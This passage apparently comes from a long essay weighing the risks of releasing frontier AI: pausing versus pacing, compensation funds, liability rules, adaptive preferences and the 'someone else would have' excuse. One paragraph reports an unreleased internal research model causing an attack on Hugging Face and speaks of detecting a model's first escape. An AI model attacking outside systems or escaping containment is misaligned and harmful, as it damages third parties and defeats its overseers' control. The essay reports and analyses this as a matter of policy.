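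He proposed three steps. Independent evaluators would work inside each leading company with access similar to an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where competition law is an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step.

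Amodei thinks a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023 because the models were too simple for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. He compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argues that an extra year or two of research could now greatly reduce the risk. His argument supports the idea that people learn by working with real systems, but his researchers can study a model without selling it to the public.

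In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He proposes laws that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and limit how fast AI can improve itself. Anthropic had already begun working with embedded evaluators by then.

If Kapoor and Narayanan are right, a company that controls its agents properly has less need to slow down. They disagree with Amodei less than it seems, because they also want to pace frontier development, through standards for how companies organise and govern themselves. The two sides differ mainly on how quickly they expect each warning to be followed by a more dangerous one.

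### Risking everyone at once

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, thinks developers should not take these risks at all. He imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising drawbridge. The jump would save five minutes but has a 1% chance of killing the passenger and his family, so the passenger refuses. Häggström argues that Altman faced a similar choice in 2025 over whether to release GPT-5. He admits that a new model can do far more good than saving five minutes, but says that everyone's life was at stake, nobody knew the probability of disaster, and hardly anyone could refuse.

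Even a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people means 8,000 expected deaths. Häggström takes that figure seriously but doesn't think it settles the matter, because philosophers disagree about how to treat tiny chances of enormous harm. He believes the actual risk is in double-digit percentages, which many people would dispute. He puts the burden on developers to show before deployment that the risk is small.

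The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has suggested that each person choose a "Faust parameter", the highest chance of human extinction they would accept in exchange for continued AI development. His own is 2%. Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each release separately. If each release had an independent 2% chance of killing everyone, humanity's chance of surviving 35 releases would be about 49% (0.98^35).

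A model that resembles a harmless one is likely to be harmless too, so the risks probably wouldn't be independent, and the total would rise more slowly than this. But it would still rise, which is a real danger of approving models one at a time, as OpenAI did with the versions of GPT-2.

### What follows if restriction fails

Restriction also has serious problems. Companies and governments have strong reasons to evade it. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Amodei calls AI "such a glittering prize" that civilisation will find it very difficult to restrain. Open models follow the best closed ones within months.

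Restriction can also concentrate power. Bostrom describes a system meant to guard against weapons that anyone could make. Everyone would wear a device with cameras and microphones, and AI would watch for suspicious behaviour. He calculates that it would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of the world's economic output. He acknowledges that it could protect despots from rebellion, and he doesn't claim that the benefits outweigh the dangers.

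Milder controls raise a similar worry about who decides. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Amodei's company was leading the race when he proposed to slow it. Limits that the leading companies write for themselves might protect their position as well as the public. This is a good argument for having a public authority decide, but it doesn't show that nobody should.

Delay can also lead to deaths. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Suppose that slowing AI by a year would lead to 10 million deaths because cures came later, about one in six of all the deaths in a year. On average, the delay would still save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance that everyone is killed by more than one in 800. It will lower that chance only if people use the year well.

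These objections are strongest against broad controls such as universal surveillance or a halt to all AI research, and much weaker against a model's refusal to help make a pathogen. Most medical research doesn't need that help, and vetted scientists can apply for access, although the checks may exclude some honest researchers.

If restriction will eventually fail, preparation becomes more urgent, but that is no reason to release the capability sooner. Bostrom recommends slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, so that protection comes first or follows soon after. The order matters even if people will eventually build everything they can. For example, a school can install air filters without waiting for a company to release a model that could help someone make a pathogen.

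Work on biological defences has to start especially early. A six-month head start let software companies remove many flaws, but six months is too short to refit a country's buildings or stockpile enough masks. Altman's case for resilience is therefore a good reason to pay for these defences now and keep the restrictions in place meanwhile. He also excludes catastrophic risks from the harms he would accept, which supports the same conclusion.

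Withholding a model from the public may not be enough to prevent loss of control. OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that an unreleased internal research model was the main cause of the attack on Hugging Face. To prevent another such attack, developers have to contain and monitor their models during training and testing, and stop when they see the first escape.

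## Who pays during the transition, and what developers owe them

Suppose a developer correctly forecasts that a capability will do almost no harm within ten years because people will adapt to it. The people it hurts in the first year get little from that adaptation. New York's privacy law protected other women from companies that used their faces, but Abigail Roberson got nothing. A father who wires his savings to a cloned voice doesn't get the money back when other families start agreeing on secret words. Premise 5 of the adaptation argument concerns these people, and it can be false even if every forecast is right.

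### When the winners gain more than the losers lose

Economists have two standard tests for a change that may help some people and hurt others. It passes the Pareto test if somebody gains and nobody loses. It passes the weaker Kaldor-Hicks test, proposed in 1939, if the winners gain enough to compensate the losers in full and still come out ahead. The winners don't have to pay this compensation, which Feldman describes in *Kaldor-Hicks compensation* as only a "theoretical possibility".

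Suppose a million people each gain $10 from an AI tool, and criminals use the same tool to defraud a thousand other people of $5,000 each. The release passes the Kaldor-Hicks test because the users gain $10 million and the victims lose $5 million, but it fails the Pareto test because the victims are worse off. If the developer charges each user $5 and gives the money to the victims, each victim gets back the full $5,000, each user still gains $5, and the release passes both tests.

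Altman's remark that people will do "orders of magnitude" more good than bad with AI amounts to a claim that release passes the Kaldor-Hicks test. He may be right, but the thousand victims could still object that nobody collected the $5 to compensate them.

A serious defence of the weaker test is that hardly anything passes the stronger one. The economists Glick and Lozada point out that every court case has a loser, so scholars who apply economics to law needed another standard. Similarly, a government that built only roads that hurt nobody would build very few. If it instead approves many projects whose benefits exceed their costs, most people will probably lose from some but gain more from others.

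That reply works when losses are small and fall on different people each time, but not so well for image generators, because the victims of sexual fakes are nearly always women. The test also counts a dollar the same whoever loses it, even though $5,000 may be a pensioner's entire savings and many users would hardly notice $10.

Delivering compensation also costs money. In 2005, researchers at the RAND Corporation estimated that people harmed by asbestos had received about 42 cents of every dollar spent on their lawsuits. At that rate, the charge in the example would have to be about $12 per user, which is more than the tool is worth to each user. So a developer who wants to compensate victims needs a method much cheaper than lawsuits.

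### Losses that money doesn't repair

The victims in the example are easy to compensate because they lost money. If someone has lost a child, or her colleagues have all seen a sexual fake of her, there may be no payment that would make her as well off as before. The release would then fail the Pareto test however high the developer set the charge.

Courts award damages for such losses anyway, and the money can pay for treatment, a move to another city or time off work. By awarding damages, a court also officially recognizes that somebody wronged the victim. But the victim never agreed to accept money in exchange for the harm. If a company could do anything to people as long as it later paid what a court awarded, it could in effect buy their privacy or safety without their consent.

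So developers have more reason to prevent these harms than a calculation of likely damages would suggest. This is especially true of the worst catastrophes, which might bankrupt the company or leave no one alive to compensate.

### People who never use the product

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson rejects adding up everyone's risks and benefits. In *Seven Myths of Risk* (2000), he points out that economists who follow the Pareto test won't take money from a rich man to help a poor woman if the man objects, yet standard risk analysis allows a factory to expose her to danger against her will if the same man profits enough from it.

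One of Hansson's examples is a gas leak at a chemical plant. The manager can send in the only qualified repairman, who will have a 90% chance of dying, or she can release the gas, which will give each of 10,000 neighbours a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying. Sending the repairman means 0.9 expected deaths and releasing the gas means 10, so a manager who minimises expected deaths must send him. Hansson doesn't think she is irrational if she refuses because sending the repairman would be unfair to him.

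Hansson's alternative starts from a right not to be exposed to risk by other people. The right can't be absolute, or nobody could drive a car. Nor can it require everyone's actual consent, since each person could then veto everybody else's activities. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, works towards a rule by correcting a series of simpler ones:

| Proposed rule: a person may be exposed to a risk only if | Hansson's objection |
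|---|---|
| somebody gains more than she risks | Others can exploit her for their own benefit |
| she herself gains more than she risks | Strangers' driving doesn't benefit her, so she could stop all traffic |
| she gains from a system in which several people accept the same risk | People can't exchange different kinds of risk |
| she gains from a social system of risk-taking | One class could take nearly all the danger for a tiny advantage |
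| she gains from such a system and it is equitable | None, though he calls the rule preliminary |

The fourth rule lets people exchange different risks and benefits. For example, a woman may live near a factory whose products she never buys, while its customers live near the factory that makes the products she does buy. Hansson added the fifth rule because such an exchange can leave everyone slightly better off than they would be outside society and still be very unequal.

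This helps answer objections about people who never use AI. If a woman who has never opened an image generator complains that she gets nothing from it, a developer could fairly reply that she still benefits from AI if it helps her doctor or makes her bank better at stopping fraud. She also exposes other people to risks whenever she drives.

Hansson requires that a person exposed to a risk get a fair share of the benefits, not just some benefit. Sexual image tools put most of the danger on women, while most of their users are men. A possible medical benefit that everyone receives equally would not correct that imbalance. Developers could correct it by blocking the tools or compensating the women.

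A weakness of his rule is that "equitable" is vague. A generous reader could count all the benefits of modern life as part of the exchange and approve almost anything. Still, the rule makes developers answer the better question of why this woman should face the risk, and it isn't enough to say that other people enjoy the product.

### Who could have prevented it most cheaply?

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the law should try to minimise the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. One way to do this is to charge the cost of a harm to whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. That party will then prevent the harm whenever doing so costs less than paying for it.

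Suppose the developer in the example could add a safety check for $1 million that would stop 80% of the fraud. If victims bear their own losses, the check costs the developer $1 million and saves it nothing. If the developer has to compensate them, adding the check cuts its bill from $5 million to $2 million, with $1 million going to the check and $1 million to the remaining victims. The developer will then add the check without being ordered to, and the charge per user will fall from $5 to $2.

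Others can sometimes prevent a harm more easily than the developer can. Banks could stop accepting voiceprints more easily than a developer could find every criminal who clones a voice. Similarly, the card networks and a few banks could curb spam in a way that millions of recipients could not. But X could remove Grok's undressing feature far more easily than women could remove their photographs from the internet.

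Calabresi's principle can be harsh if applied mechanically. Taking an old scanner offline may be the cheapest way to protect a hospital's network, but a hospital with no security staff may not know that the scanner is exposed, and making the hospital pay for an attack won't give it that staff. A party can prevent harm cheaply only if it knows about the danger and is able to act, and the developer often learns of the danger first.

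### Two schemes that pay victims

The United States already has a compensation scheme that resembles the $5 charge. In the early 1980s, lawsuits over a whooping cough vaccine drove several manufacturers out of the market, and doctors feared shortages. In 1986, Congress created a fund for people injured by vaccines, paid for by a tax of 75 cents for each disease a dose protects against. A dose of the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine is therefore taxed $2.25.

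Injured people don't have to prove that the manufacturer did anything wrong. If their injury appears on an official table and began within a set time after vaccination, the fund normally presumes that the vaccine caused it. The fund has paid more than $5 billion since 1988. In return, manufacturers received strong protection from lawsuits.

The scheme has faults, including long waits and a $250,000 limit on payments for pain and suffering. A separate American programme, which covers Covid-19 vaccines, shows how much a scheme's rules matter. It gives people only a year to file and pays nothing for pain and suffering. By 2025 it had received about 14,000 claims related to Covid-19 and paid only a few dozen.

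Nuclear power has a different scheme, which Congress created in 1957 because companies would not build reactors without a limit on their liability. Owners must carry $500 million of private insurance for each plant. If an accident costs more, every reactor owner in the country must contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, which brings the total available to more than $16 billion. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, insurers quickly began paying the living expenses of families who had left their homes.

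Sharing the cost gives every owner a reason to care about safety at other companies' plants. But the limit may be too low for a very bad accident. The owner of the Fukushima plant in Japan has paid victims several times the American maximum. American victims would have to rely on Congress for compensation above the limit.

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, favours a similar arrangement for a narrow set of AI catastrophes. Only the developer would be liable, up to a limit, whether or not it was at fault. Victims would then know whom to claim from, and insurers would know the most they could lose.

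Both existing schemes combine compensation with regulators who decide which vaccines companies may sell and which reactors they may run. That regulation matters because a vaccine manufacturer pays the same tax whether its product is unusually safe or only just acceptable. To avoid the same problem, a fund for AI victims would need either a regulator that set safety standards or higher charges for careless developers.

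A compensation fund for AI harms would be harder to run than one for vaccine injuries. A clinic knows which vaccine it gave, but a fraud victim rarely knows which program cloned her son's voice, or whether any program did. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) cites a proposal that avoids this problem by insuring everyone against personal injury, regardless of fault. New Zealand has had such a scheme for accidents since 1974. It pays for treatment and lost wages but doesn't replace stolen savings.

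### AI liability in 2026

Most people harmed by AI have to rely on ordinary lawsuits. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it is unclear whether existing liability law is suitable for general-purpose AI. A victim may struggle to connect her injury to a particular design choice, partly because companies don't publish everything about how they manage risks. Several companies may also be involved, since often one builds the model, another puts it into an app and a third offers the app to customers.

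Users have made some progress in holding AI developers liable for harm. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother sue the chatbot company Character Technologies under product liability law after her 14-year-old son killed himself, and the company agreed to settle the following January. A 2024 EU directive extends product liability to software, including AI, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to apply it. But the European Commission has withdrawn a separate proposal that would have made it easier to prove fault in AI cases.

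A victim can win her case and still collect very little. Suppose a cloned voice costs somebody $100,000. The jury puts 10% of the fault on the victim for not checking, 30% on the company that offered the cloning service and 60% on the person who used it, who has no money. The result depends on the rules of the state:

| How the state treats fault | What the victim can collect |
|---|---|
| It subtracts the victim's share, and each defendant pays only its own | $30,000 |
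| It subtracts the victim's share, and either defendant may have to pay all the rest | $90,000 |
| It bars any victim who was partly at fault | Nothing |

The second rule, joint and several liability, matters a great deal in AI cases because the person who misused the tool often has no money or can't be found.

Jurors may also blame victims for what an AI system did. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors and each divide the fault in two cases. In one, a fake kidnapping, a wife's TikTok videos had made it possible to clone her voice, and her husband hadn't verified the call. About 36% of the participants put some blame on the AI system. The researchers then told all the participants that an AI system isn't a legal person and required them to divide the fault among the people and companies involved.

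Some of the AI's blame moved to the victim or the user in 27% to 73% of the cases where a participant had blamed the AI, depending on how the researchers calculated it. Participants worked alone and online, so a real jury might reason differently. But in a state with the third rule, even a small shift of blame could leave a victim with no compensation. Nguyen and colleagues suggest joint and several liability for anyone who deploys or uses generative AI without reasonable care. Colorado's 2026 law on discrimination by automated decision systems instead divides fault between developers and deployers according to their share.

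It is also unclear how far insurance will cover harm from AI. Trout reported in 2025 that brokers generally expected existing policies to cover most or all of the kinds of AI harm seen so far. Some insurers have since tried to exclude AI, and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) cites a report that Berkshire Hathaway and Chubb won approval to drop AI coverage. Other insurers have begun selling policies designed for AI, according to *Acting with AI* (2026), which also warns that insurance alone may make companies careless. Even when insurance settles who pays, someone still has to decide who was responsible.

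A developer owes something to people harmed by misuse that it foresaw and could reasonably have prevented. It shouldn't have to pay for every crime committed with its product, just as a carmaker doesn't pay for a bank robbery because the robbers escaped in one of its cars. A developer who relies on the adaptation argument has particular reason to accept this obligation, because it has predicted that the harm will shrink, and if its prediction is right, the amount it owes will shrink too. If it won't cover victims' losses in the meantime, it is asking them to take a risk on its forecast that it won't take itself.

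### When fewer complaints don't mean less harm

Somebody has to measure the harm to know when the transition is over. Complaints are the easiest thing to count, but people stop complaining when they give up as well as when the harm ends. Americans' complaints about deceptive caller ID, for example, fell while their reported losses to phone scams rose.

The philosopher Jon Elster examined this kind of resignation in *Sour Grapes* (1983). The title refers to the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster calls this an adaptive preference, meaning a desire that changes, without the person noticing, because she can't have what she wanted. He distinguishes it from deliberately training oneself to want less, as a Stoic might. If people stop wanting privacy only because they have lost it, their contentment is poor evidence that the loss was harmless.

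Martha Nussbaum applied the idea to poor women in India in *Women and Human Development* (2000). One of them, Vasanti, had stayed for years with a husband who beat her. She disliked the abuse but saw it as part of a woman's life rather than a violation of her rights. Nussbaum concludes that governments should judge a society by what people are able to do, such as move around safely and take part in politics, as well as by how satisfied they say they are.

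This approach can become patronising if an outsider dismisses every preference she dislikes. Many people who once hated snapshots later bought cameras, and they may simply have changed their minds. It is fairer to ask people whether they would go back to something they gave up if it became safe. If many would, their silence doesn't show that society has adapted well.

Withdrawal can make the figures look even better than resignation does. Suppose 10,000 women post photographs of themselves and 1% of them, or 100, suffer abuse each year. If 4,000 stop posting and the rate stays the same, the number of victims falls by 40%, to 60, even though the women who still post are no safer.

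Surveys suggest that such withdrawal is common. In a 2017 Pew Research Center survey, 27% of Americans said they had decided not to post something after seeing others harassed online, and 13% had stopped using a service. Amnesty International surveyed women in eight countries the same year, and about a third of those who had been abused on social media had stopped giving their opinions on certain subjects. In a 2020 survey of more than 700 women journalists by UNESCO and the International Center for Journalists, 20% said they had withdrawn from all online interaction because of abuse, and 4% had quit their jobs.

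These surveys cover abuse of every kind, most of it without AI, and they depend on people's own accounts of why they left. Individual cases show how a fake can have the same effect. In 2018 strangers spread a pornographic deepfake of Rana Ayyub, an Indian journalist and outspoken critic of the government. She later wrote that she had become much more cautious about what she said online. If attacks on her fell after that, the drop might have reflected her caution rather than any improvement in how people treated her.

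A developer who wants to show that society has adapted should therefore count the people who left as well as those who complained. Their leaving is part of the harm done during the transition, and compensation schemes are unlikely to reach the people who left.

### "Someone else would have"

Many people in the industry think the victims' losses aren't really the developer's doing, because a competitor would have caused them anyway. "If OpenAI didn't release Sora, someone else would have," a former OpenAI engineer told NPR.

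In a 1975 paper on such excuses, "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It", the philosopher Jonathan Glover separated the claim that somebody else would do the same thing from the claim that one person's contribution is too small to matter.

Against the second claim, he imagined a hundred armed bandits who raid a village and each eat one villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. The next week, each bandit takes a single bean from every bowl. No bandit has noticeably harmed any villager, yet the villagers all go hungry as before. Similarly, one more generator of fake videos may hardly affect how far people trust recordings, but its developer still shares responsibility for what all the generators do together.

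Glover took the claim about replacement more seriously. He judged actions mainly by their consequences, and was sceptical of people who refuse to take part in a wrong only to keep their hands clean. If the outcome is the same, refusing helps nobody. But he insisted on counting side effects, such as the example a person sets for others.

Bernard Williams described a harder case in 1973. George, an unemployed chemist, opposes chemical and biological weapons but is offered a job developing them. If he refuses, a more enthusiastic chemist will take it. Williams thought that a theory on which George should just accept the job would miss something important, because it would treat his deepest commitments as one more consideration to weigh. A safety-minded developer who builds dangerous models because a careless rival would otherwise lead is in much the same position.

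Derek Parfit raised another objection. If two people shoot a man at the same moment and either bullet alone would have killed him, each can truthfully say that he would have died anyway, yet together they murdered him. If five AI companies each release a harmful tool because the other four will, all five have the same excuse, but the tool is available partly because they all believe it.

Even if we accept the replacement argument, it excuses a developer only if a rival would have released the same thing at the same time, on the same scale and with the same safeguards. If a tool harms 100 people a month and the rival would have released it six months later, the first developer is responsible for harming about 600 people whom nobody else would have harmed by then. Defenders can also use such a delay, as software companies did after Mythos Preview.

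Scale also depends on the developer. Google and Meta already had similar products when OpenAI launched its Sora app, but NPR observed that personalised AI videos became widely popular only with OpenAI's. The mass posting of sexualised images on X subsided once X restricted Grok, even though other programs could still make them.

The argument is strongest when a developer's restraint changes almost nothing, as when OpenAI held back voice cloning but other companies sold it. A careful company's release may also draw ordinary users away from a worse product, but a fraudster will choose whichever product has the fewest safeguards.

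A company that releases a harmful tool still has a duty to compensate the people harmed, even if another company would soon have released a similar one. A careless driver who hits a pedestrian can't normally refuse to pay because another careless driver was close behind. The company also earned the money from the tool, which is another reason it should pay.

### Who gets to decide?

After Altman's interview in October 2026, Governor DeSantis of Florida complained that a few executives were deciding for everyone. *DeSantis blasts Sam Altman for saying world should accept ‘some bad things’* (Turner, 2026) contrasts the governor's worries about AI with President Trump's position. Florida's attorney general had already sued OpenAI and Altman in June (Latin Times, *Trump's Pick for Florida Governor Byron Donalds Breaks With Him on AI*, 2026). Shortly before the interview, the state had asked a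 judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without safeguards approved by a third party, according to Sunil.

Altman replies that restriction also leaves a few firms in charge. He told Politico that some people think AI is so dangerous that one laboratory should keep it and share the gains, which he called "a completely unacceptable trade-off" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"*). He also worried that people would be "shut out" of power and control over their future (Quiroz-Gutierrez). Anthropic answered that the rules it proposes would apply only to the most advanced models.

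He has a point about restrictions that companies design themselves. Anthropic chose which organisations could use Mythos Preview, and a hospital that wasn't on the list had no say. But release doesn't give everyone a say either, because people who choose not to use a product can still have it used against them. A company can also lift a restriction later, but it can't recall an open-weight model.

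In *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, Hansson (2018) first asks who is exposed to a risk, who benefits from it and who decides, then looks for ethically troubling combinations of these roles. AI executives who decide on a release usually profit from it and face little of the danger from scams or sexual fakes. They have the same conflict of interest when they restrict a model, if the restriction keeps competitors out.

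A legislature or regulator could decide how much risk AI companies may impose without profiting from the decision, and it would have to answer to voters, including people who never use AI. It might still be slow or badly informed, and companies would lobby it. At the end of September, AI executives instead signed a voluntary agreement on standards at the White House, so they are still free to make that decision themselves.

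The public argument has often been about AI executives' opinions and character. Aronoff (2026), in *Sam Altman’s Personal Feelings About AI Are a Huge Distraction*, thinks this suits the executives because it draws attention away from how to regulate their companies. Altman's views on how much harm is acceptable are little help to someone defrauded with a cloned voice if no law establishes who must repay her.
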